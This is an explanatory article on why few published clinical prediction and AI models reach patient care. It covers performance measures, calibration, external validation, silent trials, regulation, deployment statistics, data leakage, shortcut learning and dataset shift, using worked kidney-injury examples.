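# Why few clinical AI models reach deployment: validation, regulation, liability and the case for uncertainty estimates

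## What has to happen between a published model and its use on patients?

A clinical AI model is software that takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommendation about care. It may be a short regression equation, a neural network or a large language model like the ones behind ChatGPT. By 2024, researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles on new clinical prediction models (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*), but relatively few models have entered routine clinical use.

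An article about a clinical AI model typically reports that the model did well on stored patient records. Several more steps are needed before a nurse or doctor acts on the model's output, and each can reveal problems that the earlier steps could not.

### Three kinds of clinical AI

Risk prediction models use entries in the health record, such as age, diagnoses and blood tests, to estimate a probability. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, which helps a doctor decide whether to start preventive treatment.

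Image analysis models take an X-ray, ultrasound scan or pathology slide and return a finding or a score. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that imaging tools made up nearly 80% of the AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

Generative tools write text or other content in reply to a request. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a range from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, which it said may carry risks that older medical software does not. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency was still developing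 its policy in November. A paragraph of advice is harder to mark right or wrong than a predicted risk of 12%, so the measures below suit generative tools less well than models that return a score.

### How to measure a model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which inpatients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next two days. Its data team builds a model that estimates each patient's risk from their age, blood pressure, medicines and recent blood tests. If the risk is 20% or higher, the system sends an alert, and a pharmacist checks whether the patient is taking anything that harms the kidneys.

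Now run the model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom go on to develop the injury.

| | Develop the injury | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. So even with respectable sensitivity and specificity, slightly more than half of the model's alerts send the pharmacist to a patient who doesn't have the condition.

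Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop the injury, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, gives 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so its positive predictive value drops to 14%.

All of these figures depend on the alert threshold. With a lower threshold, the model catches more injuries but gives more false alerts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not by a statistical formula. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds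 from 5% to 40%.

The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed the injury than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers routinely report the AUC, and sometimes little else. The review *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found machine learning models with AUCs from about 0.81 to 0.99, but several studies reported a high AUC without analyzing the threshold or how many alerts staff would receive.

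The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If a programming error halved every risk that the kidney model returns, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But a patient whose real risk is 30% would be given a risk of 15%, which is below the threshold, so nobody would check her medicines.

The error has destroyed calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

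Real models fail in this way too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on data from two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, so choosing by AUC would have slightly favoured NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Miscalibration can also affect only part of the range. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tests a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model had an AUC of 0.81 and its predictions were good up to a risk of about 15%, but above 20% it overestimated risk.

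A model with a modest AUC can still be good, because the spread of risks in a population limits the AUC that any well-calibrated model can achieve there. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose events occurred at exactly the rates that their risk scores predicted. The AUC was only 0.67 when most people had middling risks, in a bell curve, and 0.93 when most had risks near 0% or 100%. A single cut-off for a "good" AUC therefore makes little sense.

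### From the research file to the ward

Development begins with choosing what to predict, and a project can fail at this step. Deng and colleagues complain that many teams choose an outcome because the records happen to contain it, and end up with a prediction that nobody can act on. The kidney model's prediction is at least tied to an action, the pharmacist's check. The team then fits the model to, say, five years of the hospital's records. This shows only that the model describes those patients.

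Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how misleading a model's performance can be when it is measured on the small sample used to fit it. They took data on 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial and fitted models to predict death within 28 days to random samples of various sizes. Ten of the 14 predictors were noise. They then scored each model on the same patients they had fitted it to. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model fitted to the full dataset scored 0.815. A team with only one small sample could therefore have published a nearly perfect AUC by chance.

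A model usually performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data, and internal validation corrects for this. Researchers might divide their records into ten groups, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and rotate until every group has served as the test. Or they might refit the model on many resampled versions of the data and measure how far performance drops. Collins and colleagues advise against the popular single random split, which wastes data and tempts researchers to split again until they like the result. Done well, internal validation estimates performance on further patients from the same source, but it gives no direct evidence about patients from elsewhere.

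The kidney team needs external validation, which tests its model on patients from another place or a later period. It might, for example, send the model to a hospital in another city. Riley and colleagues stress that researchers should apply the original model to the new data without refitting it, then compare its predictions with what happened. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, call the property being tested transportability.

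Success in one other country does not show that a model will work everywhere. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, list six things that can differ between uses: equipment, population, site, clinical task, period and workflow. Most of the studies they reviewed tested for differences in equipment and, less often, site. Collins and colleagues call the label "validated" arguably misleading, because performance will vary between places and periods and no study can prove a model permanently valid.

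External validation also, as a rule, uses stored data, and stored data are tidier than a working hospital. In the kidney team's research file, each blood result might carry the time at which a nurse drew the sample. On the ward the laboratory takes two hours to return it, so the live model has to manage without. A silent trial brings out this sort of problem. The hospital runs the model on current patients, in real time, and hides the output from the clinicians who treat them. (Many researchers call this shadow mode.)

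*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. The team then ran it on 523 kidney images from new patients in a silent trial, where its predictions did not affect treatment. The AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every image. The new patients were younger, and the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the problem was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of data, the model reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

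Some silent trials are less informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that researchers overwhelmingly reported the AUC and similar statistics, while far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site had established. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

Even a perfect silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to a model's output, because they never see it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent deployment of software that reads tissue slides can test accuracy, speed and reliability, but cannot directly show that pathologists' workload falls. An impact study shows clinicians the output and compares the results with usual care. The kidney team could give alerts to half its wards, chosen at random, and count injuries, changed prescriptions and hours of pharmacist time in both groups. Accurate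 alerts might achieve nothing if the pharmacist was already watching those patients, or do harm if staff stopped a drug that a patient needed. Researchers can calculate net benefit, an estimate of whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm, but the calculation assumes that clinicians act on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore puts a smaller study of usability and human behaviour before the randomised trial.

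### Cleared, deployed, used

Regulatory clearance does not come at a fixed point in this sequence. It concerns whether a product meets the legal requirements for its stated purpose, and some clinical software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Where the law does apply, it can apply long before a product is sold. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board in the United States has to determine whether a system counts as a medical device before a silent trial. Clearance also does not imply that an impact study has taken place. An analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (2026), found that the FDA had authorised devices whose clinical effectiveness no study had evaluated.

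A model is deployed when its output becomes a routine part of the care of real patients. For the kidney model, this means that the hospital connects it to the record system, decides who receives the alerts, and leaves it on. Deployment is separate from regulatory clearance, because hospitals may not install a cleared product and may deploy a model that needed no clearance. Clinicians may also ignore a deployed model for years, or consult a chatbot that their hospital never installed.

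Published accounts blur these differences, and a system described as "deployed" may not be in clinical use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that British researchers "deployed" in shadow mode, meaning that it analysed X-rays in a real-world setting but no radiologist could see the results. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, count a web calculator as an implemented model, although the existence of a calculator does not show that any clinic relies on it.

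After deployment the hospital has to keep checking the model, because patients, treatments and recording habits change. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that useful monitoring covers workload, fairness between groups of patients and staff complaints as well as accuracy, and that it leads to action more readily when someone has the authority and a procedure to fix the problems it finds. Monitoring is harder when the model succeeds, because if the pharmacist's checks prevent kidney injuries, the alerts for the patients who benefited are counted as false.

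When a model's performance slips, the smallest fix is recalibration, which shifts or rescales the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. A team can also re-estimate the weight of each predictor or add new predictors. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a coronary disease model, developed at 18 European and American centres, whose predictions were too high and too extreme for patients in Innsbruck. Re-estimating the weights on the Innsbruck data improved its calibration. The repaired model is in effect a new one, and Deng and colleagues want hospitals to validate it again before deploying it.

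## How many published models reach patients, and where do the rest stop?

No register tracks clinical AI models from publication to use, so researchers study what became of them using samples of articles and surveys of the people who built the models or might be running them.

The figure of nearly 250,000 articles comes from one such sample. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), Arshi, Wynants and colleagues searched two large medical databases for the years 1995 to 2020 and found 5.7 million records. They screened 410 randomly chosen records from each year. Of those 10,660 records, 222 described developing a model, about half of them by regression. Scaling up to all the records gives an estimate of about 148,000 articles, plus or minus 23,000 for sampling error. The other 100,000 come from extending the growth trend back to 1950 and forward to 2024.

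The headline number is less certain than it looks, and it may well be too low. The team excluded non-English articles and used search terms that predate the popularity of machine learning. It also counted articles rather than models, and one article may develop several models or only update an old one.

The same screening found 48 articles that externally validated a model, or roughly 36,000 when scaled up. That is one validation article for every four development articles, but the ratio is less encouraging given which models those articles tested.

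### What happened to 109 of them

The same group searched for every later article, up to February 2022, that cited the 109 regression articles in its sample. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) report finding 66 external validation articles, 25 of them about a single model. They found none for 91 of the 109 original articles. After allowing for the shorter follow-up of recent articles, they estimated the chance of external validation at 13% within five years of publication and 16% within ten.

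These figures leave out validation in the original article, which 14 teams had done. Counting both, 25 of the 109 articles (23%) had a model with some external validation. Investigators with no link to the original authors had tested only ten. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because citation searches miss many studies.

Impact studies were rarer still. One model had two, published six and eight years after the original article. Both reported better outcomes, but neither was a controlled experiment. The probability that a model would have an impact study within ten years was 1% (margin of error 0% to 4%). Of the 109 articles, 35 appeared in at least one literature review, about twice the number whose models were tested on new patients. Outside this sample, a 2024 review cited by Deng and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of clinical machine learning systems.

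### How far the neurosurgical models got

The cohort contains only regression models. The most detailed count for a sample that includes machine learning comes from neurosurgery. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,063 studies from 2015 to 2026 by the furthest stage each reported.

| Furthest stage reported | Studies | Share |
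|---|---|---|
| Development only | 679 | 63.9% |
| External validation, including on later patients | 332 | 31.2% |
| Release of a usable tool, such as a web calculator | 34 | 3.2% |
| Prospective clinical evaluation | 15 | 1.4% |
| Impact or implementation study | 0 | 0% |
| Regulatory clearance or documented routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

Ghimire and colleagues add up the last four rows and describe 4.9% of the studies as "at the stage of clinical use". That is generous, because two-thirds of these studies had only released a tool, and just three reported clearance or routine use.

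However, the review recorded what each article reported and did not follow the models afterwards. If a hospital adopted one of the 679 models two years later, that model would still be counted in the top row, so the 0.3% figure is a lower bound.

Poor reported accuracy does not seem to explain why these models stopped short of patients. The average AUC was 0.86 across the 451 studies that reported one, and it was the same among those with external validation. But results varied so much that a model's AUC in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.68 and 0.94. Only 35 studies reported an AUC below 0.70. Ghimire and colleagues think this pattern fits selective publication, in which case counting articles also misses failed models that were never published.

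Saelmans and colleagues searched for articles describing models already in clinical use and found 37 from 2010 to 2024, covering 56 models. Eighteen of the models were web applications, and the other 38 were in a hospital's information system or a decision aid for patients. Researchers had externally validated 15 of the 56. Two hospital groups, in Taiwan and Austria, accounted for a quarter of the models, and both had set up standing teams of clinicians, data scientists and hospital IT specialists early on.

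Dividing 56 by 250,000 (0.02%) does not give a valid deployment rate. Saelmans and colleagues excluded diagnostic models and models that predict when an event will happen, and hospitals are not required to publish an article about the models they install.

### The figure of "under 1%"

Deng and colleagues incorrectly state that fewer than 1% of 10,462 machine learning algorithms had any reported external validation. They take this figure from *Systematic Reviews of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Kolasa, Admassu and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 220 earlier reviews.

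In the preprint of that work, "below 1%" refers to the 90 of 10,963 studies that compared a model with human experts. The model performed about as well as the experts in 50 of those studies, better in 33, and worse in four.

Comparison with clinicians is a different test from external validation. A model might outperform radiologists on images from the hospital that supplied its training data but fail at another hospital, or pass external validation without ever being compared with a doctor. The preprint's discussion section nevertheless treats the figure as the rate of external validation, and Deng and colleagues repeat it in that sense. Kolasa and colleagues also worked largely from the text of reviews, so they could easily have missed validations that the reviews didn't mention.

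Reviewers who read the primary studies mostly find higher rates:

- *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* covers 152 machine learning studies from all fields, of which 19 (13%) included external validation.
- In intensive care, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* puts the share at 14.7% of 572 studies, rising to 23.9% by 2023.
- For heart disease and stroke, Liu, Arena and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, found that 18% of 101 models had faced patients from a different place or period.
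- For chronic kidney disease the figure was 21 of 169 studies, or 12%, according to Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*.

Neurosurgery is at the high end, with validation in about a third of studies. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report under 4% for machine learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals, and *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of its records. The reviews define validation differently and cover different years, so an average would not be meaningful. In all of them, only a minority of studies include validation, but in most medical specialties the share is well above 1%.

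### Models in use that nobody has validated

The second half of Arshi and colleagues' cohort study found more clinical use than the lack of validation would suggest. For all 109 articles, they asked each article's authors whether clinicians had used the model consistently in practice, outside research. They received replies for 34 articles, and 17 said yes. The median model was in use at five sites, and a few were in use at hundreds.

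Of those 17 models, only four had an external validation after publication. None had an impact study.

Only 34 of 109 authors replied (31%), and those whose models are in use had more reason to reply. The share of models in use is 16% (17 of 109) if no model from the authors who did not reply reached a clinic, and 50% if those authors resemble the ones who did reply. Arshi and colleagues found that the two groups' models were similar in quality and AUC, which is somewhat reassuring, but some authors may still have replied because their models were in use. Authors may also overstate how widely their models are used, or may not know.

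Even 16% is far above the 0.3% in neurosurgery, partly because the survey asked about use at any time since publication. It is probably also higher because a doctor can work out a short regression score on paper, whereas a neural network needs software and someone to maintain it. The survey is therefore weak evidence about machine learning models.

The data also cannot show that validation leads to use. Validated models had 2.7 times the odds of being in use, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.4 to 22 times, so the data are compatible with validation greatly raising the odds, having no effect, or lowering them.

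Clinical guidelines are one route into practice, but they name few models. *The Inclusion and Intended Use of Prediction Models in Clinical Guidelines* examined 20 guidelines on five conditions in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and found that they named nine models in total. Fifty-nine articles reported external validation of these models. But the guidelines often recommended a model for a different setting, moment or group of patients than its developers intended, which made that evidence less applicable.

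Hospitals can also buy models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals. It found that 69% used predictive AI (the text of the article gives 66%), and 70% reported using AI to predict inpatients' risks or trajectories. AI helped interpret medical images at 55% of hospitals and recommend treatments at 41%. Some other uses, such as scheduling and billing, are not clinical.

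The share of hospitals reporting predictive AI integrated with their electronic record system fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Hospitals may have switched models off, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 analysis counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while the 2024 figure excluded them.

Two-thirds of hospitals use predictive models, yet few published models reach patients. Both can be true because the survey counted hospitals, while the literature reviews counted models. If a record-system company switches on the same deterioration score in a thousand hospitals, the share of hospitals using predictive models jumps, but the share of published models in use doesn't change. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% used models from the company that supplied their record system, 68% used models from other companies, and 55% had developed some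 themselves. A vendor's model may have no development article, and would then be missing from every sample described above.

A hospital also counts as a user regardless of how many models it runs or whether its doctors look at the output. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 71% of adopting hospitals in 2024 said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 63% a year earlier, and 58% said they monitored models after installing them. The survey did not ask for the results of these checks. Local checks are useful, but if hospitals don't publish them, other hospitals have to repeat the work.

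### Why external validation is rare

Much of the reason so few published models reach patients is that deploying one does little for a researcher's career. Markowetz, a cancer researcher, writes in *All models are wrong and yours are useless* (2024) that his own well-cited schemes for classifying tumours never came into regular clinical use. In his account, academic promotion depends on papers and grants, and a new model brings in more of both than the slow work of getting an established model into a hospital's software.

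His best counterexample is Predict Breast, which estimates how different treatments after surgery would affect survival in early breast cancer. It needs only information that almost any doctor has readily available, such as age and tumour size. By early 2024, doctors had used it 2.5 million times. Major funders had turned it down because they thought it was unlikely to be widely used, and a charitable donation paid for its European safety marking.

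Arshi and colleagues also blame funders' preference for novelty. Neither they nor Markowetz measured its effect, so this is the informed opinion of people who work in the system. It is consistent with the neurosurgical review, in which only two of 1,063 studies aimed solely to validate someone else's model.

Researchers who want to validate a model then need patient data from a second source, which hospitals do not share freely. Many use open datasets instead, and in the intensive care review two American ones, MIMIC and eICU, accounted for 83% of the validated studies. The rising validation rate in intensive care therefore partly reflects repeated use of the same two datasets, so it is less informative for a hospital in Lagos or Leeds than it appears.

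The most basic obstacle is that articles often leave out the full model. Only 37 of the 109 articles in the cohort printed the complete formula. A regression formula consists of weights, which determine how much each fact about the patient raises or lowers the risk, and an intercept, which sets the starting level. Authors often print the weights but omit the intercept. Suppose a patient's age and blood results add 2 points on the model's internal scale. Her risk is 12% if the intercept is −4 and 27% if it is −3. An outside team that has only the weights can still rank patients and calculate an AUC, but it cannot check calibration or determine whether this patient's risk is 12% or 27%.

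For machine learning, the equivalent is the trained model and the code that prepares the data. *Bridging the gap* reports that 19% of machine learning studies share code, 8% share the trained weights, and fewer than 2% share the training data. Liu and colleagues found that 90% of the heart models came with nothing an outsider could run or check. Some companies hope to sell their models and may not want to give them away.

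In the cohort, articles that presented their model in some form were about four times as likely, at any given time, to receive their first external validation as those that did not (hazard ratio 4.25). The margin of error is wide, from 1.6 to 11. The forms counted include the full formula and looser presentations such as points scores and nomograms (charts from which a doctor reads off the risk).

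Sample size made no visible difference, and neither did reporting the model's performance. Arshi and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact, and researchers who print a usable model may also be the ones who promote it, so the analysis doesn't establish that printing a formula quadruples a model's chances. Still, printing one takes less effort than almost any other remedy.

### Standards without a gatekeeper

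TRIPOD+AI, one of two international standards that address these failings, is a 27-item reporting checklist published in 2024. Authors who follow it describe their patients and data, explain how they handled missing values, report performance properly, and say how others can obtain the full model.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study is credible. It has 16 questions about model development and 18 about model evaluation, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

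Neither standard is legally binding, and neither requires external validation. A team can comply with a reporting checklist by stating that it tested its model on a random fifth of its own data. Reviewers usually apply PROBAST+AI later, to studies that journals have already published, when a bad grade has little effect on the researchers. Editors and funders could require either standard beforehand, and Moons and colleagues list editors among the intended users, but they are not obliged to do so.

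Suleiman and colleagues applied PROBAST+AI to 169 kidney studies and judged none to be at low overall risk of bias. Ghimire and colleagues, using the older PROBAST with some additions for AI, found none among 1,063. The most common faults were in the analysis, especially missing calibration and a lack of testing beyond the original data.

Saelmans and colleagues argue that part of this severity is misplaced, because PROBAST tends to mark studies down for using routine hospital records, even though the model will be used on such data on the ward. They have a point, and a test that no study passes also doesn't help an editor choose between a mediocre study and a terrible one. But the objection doesn't excuse a missing calibration check, which a team can do with data it already holds.

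### A delay, or no plan to begin with?

Deng and colleagues believe that many projects never included a path to patients, whatever the introduction to the article promised. They think "translational lag", a term people in the field often use, is too kind because it implies that the models are on their way and that better infrastructure or clearer regulation would bring them into clinical use.

In Arshi and colleagues' cohort, the share of models with external validation rose only from 13% at five years to 16% at ten. We would expect a larger rise if the remaining models were merely slow to be validated. Among the models that were validated, the median wait was three years. A model that hasn't been externally validated after five years will probably never be.

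An earlier study followed 127 models from before 2010, however, and found that the share rose from 16% at five years to 38% at ten, which looks much more like a delay. That study used selected models, whereas the newer cohort is a random sample of mostly smaller studies. Perhaps prominent models mature slowly while ordinary ones are abandoned. Validation has also become more common in intensive care, which shows that habits can change.

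The design of the studies counts more heavily against the delay theory. Suleiman and colleagues found that 122 of the 169 kidney studies, many of them billed as "prediction", did not predict anything in the future. They classified patients who already had the disease or did not, often using measurements taken at about the same time as the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from blood and urine tests, so a model that reads the same tests and returns the same diagnosis saves nobody any trouble. (Detecting existing disease can be useful if the model works from something else, such as a photograph of the retina, and a few of the studies did this.)

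Liu and colleagues found similar carelessness about how heart disease models would be used. Four in ten of the 101 models they examined had no clearly defined prediction period. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know whether a 15% risk applies to the next two years or the next twenty.

In neurosurgery, researchers concentrated on diagnosis and on prognosis at the start of care. Only 25 studies dealt with decisions before an operation and 22 with decisions during one. Ghimire and colleagues think predictions about whether and how to operate are the most valuable and the least mature.

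Some researchers who publish a model with no workable use may have wanted one but lacked experience. Others may have been testing a statistical method, which is a legitimate thing to publish. Markowetz asks only that this second group say so, and that everyone else include a section on what would have to happen before doctors could use the model. But for a large part of the literature, the theory that models are merely delayed seems wrong, because faster regulators and better hospital software would not help a model without a formula, a time period or a decision attached to it.

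Many of the remaining models would go unused even in a well-run system, because they serve the same purpose. Markowetz cites a review of 408 prognostic models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition. A clinic needs one or two of them but, with so little external validation, has no good way to tell which.

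## Why does a model lose accuracy at a new hospital?

When outside teams test a model, it usually scores lower than it did for its developers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep learning models for medical images, most of which did worse on outside data. Almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

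Part of this drop occurs because the developers' original accuracy figure was too high. The rest comes from real differences between hospitals, which would affect even a well-built model.

### Inflated from the start

A model overfits when it learns coincidences in the patients used to build it. Suppose the kidney team had only 20 patients who developed the injury, and tried ten predictors. With so few patients, some irrelevant blood test will happen to run high in most of the 20, and the fitting procedure will give it a large weight. The coincidence won't hold at the next hospital, but the model will still use that weight, so it will overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it for others.

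Statisticians check for this by dividing the number of events by the number of predictors, which here gives two. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review of models that predict heart damage from certain cancer drugs, found that this ratio was low in most newly built models. According to the review, performance figures are especially unstable when the ratio is below five.

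A model with more inputs needs data from more patients. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, used 52 inputs to predict which patients would die or return within a week of leaving intensive care, and calculated that they needed 7,300 to 8,800 patients. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared intensive care models across a European hospital and an American dataset, and found that simple models transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns.

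Leakage is a cruder fault, in which the inputs contain the answer. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone. The AUC was about 0.97, but staff finalise these codes after the patient has left. The codes most predictive of death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, so the inputs partly revealed the outcome the models were meant to predict.

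Ramadan and colleagues then checked 92 published studies that used the same family of datasets to predict outcomes during a hospital stay. Thirty-seven of them (40%) used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs, although the datasets' documentation warns against it. External validation on stored records could easily miss this fault, because the second hospital's records would also include codes added after the stay. A silent trial should expose it quickly, since current patients don't have those codes yet.

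Leakage can also come from the way researchers divide their data. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that screens eye photographs for 15 diseases. The developers first split the data by image, so photographs of one patient could land in both the training set and the test set. When they split by patient instead, the AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. In a small clinical test of 68 cases, the model was right 65% of the time.

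### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

An image model can also be right for the wrong reason. Training rewards it for using anything in the picture that correlates with the diagnosis, whether that is infected lung or a label that one hospital puts on its X-rays, which researchers call shortcut learning. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of a model that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so such a model is best at detecting it in patients who have already been diagnosed.

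Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another network correctly identified the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

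The team then resampled the X-rays so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, and the network did about equally well at those hospitals and in Indiana. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital than the other, the network's score rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

The same effect appears outside pneumonia, in a hip fracture model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray order.

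Taking all the images from one region doesn't reliably solve the problem. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that DeGrave and colleagues tried this with models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, but performance still dropped on outside images. DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals were using the models widely.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Pathologists now work with foundation models, which are trained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten of these models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When the models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

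Further training may partly fix this. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, took lymph node images from five Dutch centres and had a computer group them by their features in one foundation model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the centres at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00. The researchers then trained the model further to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. Afterwards the groups matched the centres at 0.01 and cancer at 0.67, although none of the five centres had supplied images for the extra training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports better robustness in every model tested.

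These are benchmark results, and nobody has yet shown that they hold in routine work at a new laboratory. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of 20 foundation models in which correcting both the stain colours and the models' internal features still left some loss of accuracy between centres.

Shortcuts are also hard to detect. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers hid parts of medical images and measured how well networks could diagnose from what was left. The AUC gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but did not reveal them for glaucoma. Maps of the regions that influenced a network were not conclusive either, because a network can use the wrong feature in the right region.

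### Different patients

Even a kidney model with none of these faults will be subject to dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Huang and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in how common the condition is (label shift), and in what the inputs imply about the condition (concept shift).

Label shift is the easiest to work through. Suppose the kidney model is used on the ward mentioned earlier, where 20 patients in 1,000 develop the injury instead of 100. Its positive predictive value falls from 47% to 14%, so the pharmacist makes about six wasted checks for each useful one.

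The model's predicted risks are also too high. At the original hospital, the odds of injury were 1 to 9 (100 patients against 900). On the new ward they are 1 to 49, about 5.4 times lower. If the blood tests and other inputs separate patients with and without injury as well as before, every patient's odds should be about 5.4 times lower than the model predicts.

| Risk according to the original model | Actual risk on the new ward |
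|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 42% |

The ranking of patients, and so the AUC, need not change at all.

The simplest repair is to lower the kidney model's intercept by about 1.7, which divides all the odds by 5.4 because the model works in log odds. This corrects the risks but also changes who gets an alert. At a threshold of 20%, the system flags only patients whose risk under the original model was at least 58%. The pharmacist gets fewer false alerts, but the model misses more injuries. To catch as many as before, the hospital has to lower the threshold, which brings back the false alerts.

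Sometimes the predictions are also too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. Multiplying the log-odds by a number below 1, called the slope, corrects this. With a slope of 0.5 and no change in intercept, predictions of 10% and 90% become 25% and 75%.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that needed both corrections. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the average calibration slope was 0.50, and about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted. No single correction would have suited every hospital, because the number of deaths per 100 predicted could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189 in a new group.

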